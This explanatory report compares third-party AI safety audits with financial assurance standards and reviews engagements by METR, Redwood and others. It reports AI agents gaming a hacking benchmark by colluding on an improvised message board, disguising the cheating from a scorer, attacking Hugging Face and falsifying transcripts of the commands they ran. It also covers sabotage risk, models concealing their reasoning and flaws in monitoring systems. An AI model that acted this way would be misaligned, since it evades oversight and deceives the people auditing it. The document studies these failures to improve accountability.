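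Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate each package. The agencies gave many of them AAA, the safest grade. An analyst who thought a package deserved less could expect the bank to take its business to a more lenient competitor. The agencies' government certification did not protect anyone, because a strict agency would have lost customers at once, while a lax one faced penalties only years later, and those penalties never threatened the agencies' survival.

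He adds that punishment for bad work can be small in accounting too. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine. He also doesn't expect customers to insist on rigour. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others.

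The invented example shows how a review can add evidence and still lead to a worse decision. After a clean result from the weaker review, the chance of a flaw is 12%. A hospital might use a model only if that chance is below 5%. If it knows how limited the review was, it will turn the model down, as it would have done with no review. But if it takes "independently audited" to mean the stronger kind of review, it will believe the chance is 4% and buy the model. In that case it would have been better off without the review, even if every step of the argument for AAL-1 is true.

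Scholl objects to a licensing scheme that rewards developers with legal protection, which an AAL-1 review does not provide by itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that trading a broad liability shield for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. But the commercial pressure Scholl describes can arise without a liability shield, wherever companies choose among competing reviewers and want a good result.

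*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

### Ways to limit false confidence

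Brundage and colleagues' simplest answer is to have the auditor state the level and limits of the review. That would help the hospital if somebody there read the report and understood the levels, but it would help less if the hospital saw only the developer's announcement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, which would make it harder to leave the limits out.

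#### Disclosure and AEF-1

AEF-1 goes further and calls for evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group founded in December 2025 by evaluation organisations including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who meet the standard report who did the evaluation, what it covered, how their access was limited and what they could not publish. They also disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also cite AEF-1 for the principles that payment should not depend on the result and that evaluators should choose their own methods.

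Readers of SecureBio's disclosure about Astra can see how far the testing time fell short of the standard and give a clean result less weight. But the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The standard is voluntary, and some of the organisations behind it are also ones it is supposed to hold to account. An evaluator who fears losing access can accept poor terms and still comply with the disclosure rules by disclosing them.

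#### Who pays and who chooses

Changing who pays would address the incentive itself. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator-run fund, customers in high-risk sectors and an industry levy as possible sources of money. They don't recommend a particular funding model, but they wanted to see progress towards one by the end of 2026. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool the money, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

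A pool stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor only if somebody else also chooses the auditor. Random assignment would prevent such shopping, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to push auditors to improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, because its auditors could earn more by being accurate, whatever the plant thought of them. To copy this, AI auditing would need a way to score accuracy, perhaps by having a second team repeat part of the work or by checking earlier conclusions after an incident.

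Even an auditor with guaranteed pay depends on the developer for access. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, and for evaluators to keep full editorial control. If a company fell out with one group, the others would still evaluate it.

#### Someone to check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the technical staff in Gujarat measured pollution again. Repeat audits would begin to replace guessed detection rates with measured ones. Brundage and colleagues want people from outside both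 AI and auditing to be significantly represented on the body's board, to keep it from serving the industry.

Setting up such a body with real powers would probably require legislation, and legal duties have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. The Gujarat plants were also meeting a legal duty when they paid for reports under the old arrangement, and those reports were badly wrong.

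### More trust or more accuracy

People seem to support outside checks. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models. This finding doesn't show whether a good test result would make anyone trust a model more.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study* (2023), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland with KPMG, came closer to measuring trust. In its survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were ways of assuring that people used it responsibly. The examples ranged from codes of conduct to review by an independent board, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of outside review. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions without seeing a report.

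More trust is an improvement only if it matches the facts. In the invented example, a clean result from the weaker review justifies lowering the estimated chance of a flaw from 17% to 12%. A reader who does this gains both trust and accuracy. A reader who lowers it to 4% becomes too trusting and less accurate than before the review, and the money spent on the review is wasted on a reader who ignores it and stays at 17%. In a poll that measured only how reassured people feel, the reader at 4% would score highest despite being the least accurate of the three.

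Website privacy seals show how inaccurate a trusted certification can be. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified websites, using separate data on their safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to check applicants, and sites with the most to gain from looking respectable had a strong reason to apply. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were slightly safer than average.

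## Which real assessments reach the first two levels

Brundage and colleagues assign a level to only one real engagement by name, METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, which they count among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so the judgment is not entirely impartial. The other levels given here are inferences from the paper's criteria. Under those criteria, an AAL-1 auditor spends weeks on one system and accepts most of what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor spends months and relies mainly on evidence gathered directly.

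### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried very little sabotage risk. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by quietly doing poor work on safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review the report as a pilot of a possible future accountability process. The stakes were low because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 fell below the threshold at which its policy would rely on such a report.

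METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work by a small team, from 20 August to 28 October. The team received both the full report and the version Anthropic planned to publish, along with a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. They also saw sample data from tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence behind the decision on the threshold. They could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic let them ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

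METR had measured the abilities of Claude models before, but for this review it worked mainly from documents, written answers and interviews. To get the company on record about the most important points, METR asked it to confirm a list of assumptions. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that METR knew about every unusual feature that could make the model much more capable. METR had first used such a checklist a few months earlier, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

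Anthropic's completed checklist was a set of written representations, so METR looked for ways to test it. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether they believed the same things. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR had completed one interview by the time of publication. The interview revealed no substantial inconsistency, but one employee could not confirm everything on the checklist, so METR had to take most of the answers on trust. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models.

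#### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Anthropic had given three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. METR accepted the first reason and mostly accepted the other two.

Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic expected a model with a deceptive motive to reveal it there. METR's main objection was that the model might instead act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without needing to reason about it in writing. The model might recognise a test in the same way, which would make Anthropic's tests of its goals less reassuring. METR still thought this unlikely to create a significant risk, given experience with earlier models and the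 model's limited abilities.

METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complicated for a model. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions. METR said that if the company took none, current models might already be able to do these things.

#### What the unredacted text made possible

Because METR had read the full report, it could assess Anthropic's cuts in ways that readers of the published version could not. Anthropic had removed some technical details about how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that these cuts were relatively small and that Anthropic had marked each of them in the published text. It also thought Anthropic's reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, were justified on balance.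 According to METR, the only cuts that mattered to its own conclusions concerned the growth in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication. METR says Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review as written. METR took no fee for the review, in line with its usual policy. However, a few METR staff had commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's report, so METR was partly reviewing work its own staff had tried to improve.

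#### How well the review fits AAL-1

The review matches AAL-1 in its length, its focus on two closely related models and its dependence on company statements. An AAL-1 auditor is also supposed to run private tests of the system and ask how the company governs safety, but METR relied on earlier measurements and seems to have asked little about governance beyond whether anyone had blown the whistle. However, METR saw more documents than AAL-1 requires, because Anthropic's report was very similar to an unredacted safety case, which belongs to AAL-2.

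METR spent most of its effort on the company's reasoning, but a buyer who knew only that this was an AAL-1 audit might assume that METR had attacked the model's safeguards. The audit also covered only sabotage. Anthropic's report left out other dangers, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon.

### Harder cases from 2025

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended its risk analysis to future models, using what OpenAI had told it privately about its expectations and plans. Brundage and colleagues call this a step towards assessing a whole organisation. Covering the next few models could also keep a report's conclusions valid after one of them is released. But the forecast depended on statements that METR would have had difficulty checking, and OpenAI could change its plans soon afterwards. That much reliance on the company's word suggests AAL-1.

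OpenAI also asked outsiders to review drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The drafts focused on what happened when OpenAI fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous, and the reviewers sent back criticisms and recommendations. Getting this feedback before release was useful because a company can't withdraw weights once people have copied them. Brundage and colleagues list this work as an early example of outside review but don't give it a level. It looks closer to peer review than to an AAL-1 audit, because the outsiders criticised the assessment but did not independently verify that OpenAI's experiments had gone as described.

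#### When the outsider is a competitor

In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. A rival developer has the staff, computing power and practical knowledge that most evaluators lack. Its conflict of interest is unusual, because it could gain customers from an embarrassing result, whereas an auditor who hopes for more work may be too lenient. In an exchange, each company also knows that the other will judge its models, which might make both less critical.

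These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, and a reader can't tell which was stronger. The results are most useful where the reviewer describes a test that somebody else can repeat. AAL-1 has fairly light independence rules, so a competitor could perhaps meet them by disclosing its conflict of interest. A competitor's review seems unable to reach AAL-2, because the developer would have to share training logs, decision records and unredacted safety cases, the secrets it most wants to keep from a rival.

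#### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In some of these tests, they could read the models' written reasoning and internal company documents, which most evaluators cannot. Neither depends on developers for its budget, but both depend on them for access because developers take part voluntarily.

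The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers do, though still a limited amount. Publication affects the assurance level if assurance means the confidence of a sceptical outsider. An excellent government test that remains secret may help the developer fix its model without informing outsiders such as hospitals. Where the institutes publish enough for others to judge the result, their work resembles AAL-1. They have concentrated on what models can do, and an AAL-2 auditor would also have to examine how the company makes decisions.

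The deepest outside access that Brundage and colleagues knew of at the start of 2026 consisted of API testing, some non-public documents, the models' written reasoning, versions of the models without the usual refusals, one staff interview and private assurances from companies. This is well short of AAL-2 because it includes no logs or computing records and only one interview.

### Reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

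Anthropic wrote another sabotage report in February 2026, this time about Claude Opus 4.6, and again gave METR an unredacted copy and other materials. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly, but more analysis would have improved some parts.

The report changed during the review. METR received a new version on 3 March and published separate reviews of the two versions on 12 March (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version, and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinions. This is careful practice, but it is demanding for readers, who have to match each review to the right version of the report when one version was not yet public.

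Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR reviewed that section too, first as it stood on 27 April and then with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one in Anthropic's argument. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

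These objections were about the reasoning and did not depend on finding a false statement. A company can describe its survey accurately and still conclude too much from it, and an outside expert can notice this without access to the company's servers. The reviews probably belong at AAL-1, like the 2025 review, because METR again examined a case that Anthropic had prepared.

The review of the automation section covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that METR had to exclude by name.

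### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR to investigate how they had behaved. The inquiry has no assurance level because it wasn't an audit. Investigators try to explain a known harm, while auditors have to look for problems that may not have surfaced. The inquiry is still worth comparing with the scale because the investigators got a kind of evidence that AAL-1 auditors usually don't.

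Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, took part on contract. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. He calls this an excellent precedent.

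The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into programs and capture hidden strings of text. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and found a general method within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate to an automatic scorer, because they wrongly believed it would fail them for getting the right answer in the wrong way. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

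#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI dictated the terms, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the questions an auditor would have wanted to start with: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

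The investigators could not query the internal model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts, though they saw no sign that anyone had. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had interfered with the record by making it look as if it was running one command when it was running another. The examples the investigators saw were obvious trials, but they might have missed a more skilful version.

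OpenAI could redact Wijk and colleagues' report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

#### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Three investigators could not read the transcripts in six days, so they used AI for most of the reading. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice the model lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Wijk told The Indian Express that the model's analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning.

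An analysis model can mislead an auditor even if it isn't biased toward protecting the agents. It might accept an agent's excuse for uploading a malicious file and report it as the real reason. Auditors can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the model's summaries and by repeating part of the analysis with a model from a different developer, although shared training methods could give both models similar blind spots.

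METR took no fee for the inquiry. OpenAI covered the cost of the AI analysis, which METR estimated would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's list prices. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for a whole AAL-1 audit.

In late July, before the inquiry was finished, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in more depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder. If companies had already been doing this, outsiders might have examined the earlier message boards before any agent reached Hugging Face.

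### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In another engagement, which overlapped with the inquiry, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to assess the system that monitors its agents. This was a pilot for the embedded evaluations that several developers now favour. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

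Of the engagements described here, this pilot came closest to providing the kind of evidence AAL-2 requires. A researcher who reads a monitoring system's code can find a flaw that its designers don't know about and so couldn't have mentioned in a signed statement. But three weeks is too short for AAL-2. The pilot also covered only one system, as it stood at or before the start of the visit, and OpenAI was expanding that system while the researchers worked.

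OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, so outsiders learned much less than the company did. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. In the 2025 Anthropic review, by contrast, METR could tell readers where the redactions were and whether they mattered. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions in a similar plan by Anthropic would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

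The 2026 paper's two definitions of assurance therefore lead to different rankings. If assurance means the assessors' confidence, the OpenAI pilot could rank above the Anthropic review, at least for the monitoring system. The Anthropic review may rank higher if assurance means a sceptical reader's confidence, even though METR did less direct checking.

### Comparing the engagements

| Engagement | Main evidence | What holds it back | Level | Who assigned it |
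|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Unredacted report, sample data, written answers | METR could check few of the answers | AAL-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Analysis of capabilities; OpenAI's private statements about its plans | The forecast relied on those statements | AAL-1 | Inference |
| Outside comments on gpt-oss | Draft risk assessments | Criticism of a document | Below AAL-1 | Inference |
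| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other | Assessments of each other's systems | Each reviewer was a competitor | AAL-1 at most | Inference |
| UK and US government institutes | Tests before release, with some reasoning and documents | Limited publication; focus on models | AAL-1 | Inference |
| METR on Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | Unredacted reports and other materials | Anthropic prepared the case under review | AAL-1 | Inference |
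| Hugging Face inquiry | About 1,300 transcripts; talks with staff | OpenAI restricted the questions and dates | None, as it was not an audit | Inference |
| METR and Redwood inside OpenAI | Internal code, documents, some staff | Three weeks, one system, broad public summary | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence | Inference |

None of these engagements meets all the criteria for AAL-2. Combining them wouldn't meet the criteria either, even for OpenAI, which appears in most rows. Different people examined different systems at different times, and nobody took responsibility for a conclusion about the company. A lead auditor would have to find out, for instance, whether the monitoring system that METR and Redwood studied would have noticed the message boards used in the Hugging Face attack.

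The levels also poorly describe assessments that are deep in one respect and shallow in another. The embedded researchers had better technical evidence than AAL-1 requires, and the 2025 reviewers had better documents. Giving each assessment the lower level is the cautious choice, because readers may otherwise assume that the auditor did everything the higher level implies.

### How much capacity exists

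In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI had substantially fewer resources. These figures were approximate, and some will have changed.

A few hundred people could probably provide AAL-1 audits for the whole industry. Suppose ten developers each release three major models a year, and a team of five spends ten weeks on each, about as long as METR spent on Anthropic's 2025 report. One team could finish five reviews a year, so six teams, or 30 people, would be enough. This fits the paper's view that evaluators could cover the lower levels broadly but could not meet sudden demand for the highest.

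The calculation treats evaluators as interchangeable, but SecureBio's biologists cannot fill in for a specialist in deception at Apollo Research. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, since auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. By that standard, a team of five is far too small for AAL-2. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. If so, developers would also have to set aside staff time for every audit.

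Auditing capacity also varies by specialty and country. Ordinary security auditing is a mature business, and some leading developers already buy it. Far fewer auditing firms know how to assess the protection of model weights or attacks specific to machine learning. All the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or Britain. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. Laws on moving data across borders could prevent foreign auditors from testing those models remotely. Brundage and colleagues also found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outsiders.

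METR took part in six of the eight engagements in the table. It has more experience working inside developers than almost anyone, which is a good reason to hire it. But if it habitually misses a certain kind of problem, it will miss that problem at one company after another. Additional evaluation firms would help most if they used different methods and sometimes repeated METR's work.

### What the outsiders found

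The clearest correction came from a question on METR's checklist. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch bad intentions. If they penalise reasoning that reveals such intentions during training, the model may learn to leave the reasoning out and keep the behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

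METR found this only by asking a follow-up question, which Anthropic answered honestly. This is good evidence that a limited review can add to self-assessment, because Anthropic's staff had written the report and an internal team had already criticised it. But a company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer, and METR might never have known.

Anthropic also changed the 2025 report in response to METR's other comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the drop does not show exactly how many Anthropic fixed. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted information about the growth in computing power. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate, but kept the estimate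 itself secret.

Before METR's Hugging Face inquiry, people thought that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), but METR found that about 700 had taken part. It is less clear what OpenAI itself had missed. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, covering the whole two months in less depth, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Without METR, OpenAI might have found the same facts and published fewer of them, or it might not have found them all.

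The embedded pilot is a clearer case of outsiders finding something the company had overlooked. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

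## How limited and reasonable assurance differ in financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", a term they took from accounting, where it has a precise meaning. An accountant who gives limited assurance must meet conditions on evidence, criteria and independence, but an auditor could meet every AAL-1 requirement without meeting several of those conditions.

### A review and an audit of the same accounts

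Suppose a manufacturer reports £50 million of sales. An accountant reviewing the accounts would ask the finance director how the company records sales, then compare the total with last year's sales, goods shipped and cash received. An accountant auditing the accounts would also pick individual sales, trace them to delivery records and ask customers to confirm what they owe.

A review gives limited assurance. The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, sets the rules for reviews in ISRE 2400 (Revised), part of its *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2018). Reviewers rely mainly on questioning people who know the business and on analytical procedures, which test whether the figures fit together as expected. They state their conclusion in a negative form. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants,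 quotes the usual wording as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are not presented fairly.

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor gives a positive opinion that the accounts as a whole present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. *AS 1000* (2024) sets out the general rules for audits of American public companies. It was issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises those companies' auditors.

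A company's own financial figures have no assurance level, however accurate they are, because the level describes what an independent accountant did to check them. Management therefore cannot obtain one by checking its own work more carefully. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements. By that comparison, a system card that nobody outside the developer has checked is like unaudited accounts.

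The IAASB kept two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, when it proposed changes to its general assurance standard in 2011. The AAL scale for AI audits has four, and its names may confuse accountants. For example, AAL-2 is called "moderate assurance", a term older international standards used for the level of assurance a review provides.

### What each grade requires

Auditors try to limit the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong. They estimate this risk by multiplying the chance that the accounts contain a material error by the chance that their tests would miss it. Suppose the chance of a material error is 40%. An auditor who will accept a 5% overall risk needs tests that miss no more than 12.5% of such errors, while a reviewer who will accept 20% can use tests that miss half of them. These percentages are invented, and accountants set their own using professional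 judgment.

A reviewer may accept more risk than an auditor, but under ISRE 2400 the review must still produce a "meaningful level of assurance", which means that it is likely to increase users' confidence in the accounts. Brundage and colleagues apply an easier test when they call the evidence from AAL-1 meaningful, because they compare it with self-assessment alone.

An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, so if the manufacturer earns £10 million, an error of £500,000 would probably be material. Practitioners use the same materiality threshold for limited and reasonable assurance, according to ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*. A reviewer therefore looks for errors of the same size as an auditor does, but is less likely to find them.

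In both limited and reasonable assurance, the accountant judges the accounts against agreed criteria. For instance, a financial reporting framework defines when a company may count a sale, so two accountants checking reported sales of £50 million apply the same definition.

Limited assurance requires as much independence as reasonable assurance. For reasonable assurance, AS 1000 requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. An auditor doesn't meet this requirement if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. For limited assurance, ISRE 2400 requires reviewers to follow the ethical rules that apply to them, including those on independence.

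### Checking AAL-1 against these requirements

Brundage and colleagues concede, citing AS 1000, that AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields. An example of where AAL-1 falls short is their sample conclusion that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

Frontier AI audits lack agreed criteria, so two competent teams could get identical test results and disagree about whether the model's help was reliable or the attack novel. For a narrow claim, the company and the auditor could write the criteria themselves. ISAE 3000, which covers subjects other than past financial information, allows criteria written for a single engagement if readers can see them. For example, they might agree in advance that the claim is false if the model completes more than five of 100 unpublished hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each.

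That rule would also give a rough materiality threshold, but a poor one. Accountants can add errors together because they measure them all in money, but dangerous abilities have no common unit. One working attack on a power grid could matter more than 20 on badly protected websites.

AAL-1 also has no clear test of when the auditor has enough evidence. The level is described largely by time and access, while a reviewer of financial statements has to keep working until the evidence supports a conclusion. If the reviewer finds signs of a material misstatement, ISRE 2400 requires more procedures. An AAL-1 team that finds signs of a problem near the end of its allotted time has no comparable duty, and may have no right to stay. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to be able to change the scope of their work as they go, so a contract could provide for this.

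In one respect AAL-1 evidence is better than a reviewer's, because the team tests the model directly. But analytical procedures are of little use in an AAL-1 audit. They help in a financial review because sales, stock and cash are linked, so a false sales figure tends to cause a mismatch elsewhere in the accounts. A model's skill at biology need not match anything in the company's other records. ISCA warns that a review may not suit banks or insurers, because questions and analytical procedures may leave too much risk in such complex businesses. A frontier developer with many models and frequent changes seems closer to a bank than to a small manufacturer.

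AAL-1's reliance on written representations is harder to judge, but on this point AAL-1 is much closer to a review than to an audit, because reviewers also depend heavily on management's answers. Taking most of a company's statements at face value in effect assumes that the company is honest. AS 1000 forbids auditors to assume that management is either honest or dishonest, or to settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive".

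Even AAL-2 is hard to equate with reasonable assurance in financial auditing, because its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A financial auditor has to obtain reasonable assurance that financial statements are free of material misstatement from fraud as well as from error.

AAL-1's narrow scope is a smaller problem, because accountants also give opinions on a single account, such as a cash balance, rather than the whole company. Such an opinion is sound as long as nobody reads it as a statement about the company's debts.

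AAL-1's lighter independence rules are a more serious difference, because accountants reduce only the amount of checking for limited assurance, while AAL-1 also reduces how independent the auditor must be from the company. An evaluator who depends on a developer for free computing power and future access would probably fail the reasonable investor test.

### When the company refuses access

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence for an opinion must either withdraw or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they cannot give one. This rule is in AS 1000, with details in AS 3105. The international counterpart is ISA 705. Under ISA 705, if management blocks access during an audit, the auditor must ask for the restriction to be lifted, raise it with the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap could hide a material error in one area, the auditor can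 qualify the opinion by making an exception for that area. If the possible effects are widespread as well as material, the auditor withdraws or disclaims.

Similarly, if reviewers cannot obtain limited assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, ISRE 2400 requires them to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement.

Brundage and colleagues cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents for drawing adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. Drawing such inferences goes further than the usual remedy in those standards. A refusal may make a financial auditor more suspicious of fraud, but an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, requires evidence that they are.

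There is still a case for the tougher approach in AI, because a developer that volunteered for an audit can carry on without an audit opinion. A listed company needs one to satisfy its regulator, so an auditor who withholds it does the company real damage.

Many of the limits on an AAL-1 audit are set in the contract, and the auditor can disclose them and still publish a favourable conclusion about everything else. But suppose a developer won't provide a version of its model without the trained refusals. If the claim is about what the model can do, the auditor needs to find any abilities the refusals hide. By the logic of ISA 705, the auditor should then disclaim a conclusion rather than report that three weeks of testing found nothing.

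### A review, agreed-upon procedures or neither

Accountants also carry out agreed-upon procedures, in which they perform specific checks agreed with the client and report the results without drawing a conclusion. India's version of ISAE 3000, as reproduced by TaxGuru, excludes both this work and consulting from assurance engagements.

| Engagement | How the tests are chosen | Main evidence | What the report gives |
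|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Client and accountant agree on them | Results of the listed checks | Findings, with no assurance |
| Review | Accountant's judgment | Questions and analytical procedures | Limited assurance, in negative form |
| Audit | Auditor's judgment | Direct tests, records and outside confirmation | Reasonable assurance, as a positive opinion |
| AAL-1 | Auditor's judgment, within agreed access | Direct tests of one system; company statements | A negative conclusion, without agreed criteria |

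AAL-1 matches none of the other three, and its nearest equivalent is a limited assurance engagement under ISAE 3000. It differs from agreed-upon procedures because the auditor chooses private tests and draws a conclusion. It resembles a review in its wording and its reliance on what the company says, but reviews under ISRE 2400 cover financial information. An AAL-1 audit could probably become an ISAE 3000 limited assurance engagement if it had a precisely worded claim, published criteria, a materiality threshold and stricter independence.

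Until then, a hurried evaluator might do better to report results as in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, for example "the model completed three of 100 tasks". Other people can weigh that result themselves, whereas "we found no evidence" implies a judgment that four days of testing may not support. But a hospital would struggle to interpret the number alone, and a developer with a say in the procedures could steer the evaluator towards easy ones.

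### The European plan to start limited and tighten later

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum now and expect some developers to need much more later. The European Union planned a similar progression for companies' reports on environmental and social matters. Its 2022 directive required limited assurance from an outside auditor. According to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, the European Commission was due to adopt limited assurance standards by October 2026 and, after a feasibility assessment, reasonable assurance standards by October 2028.

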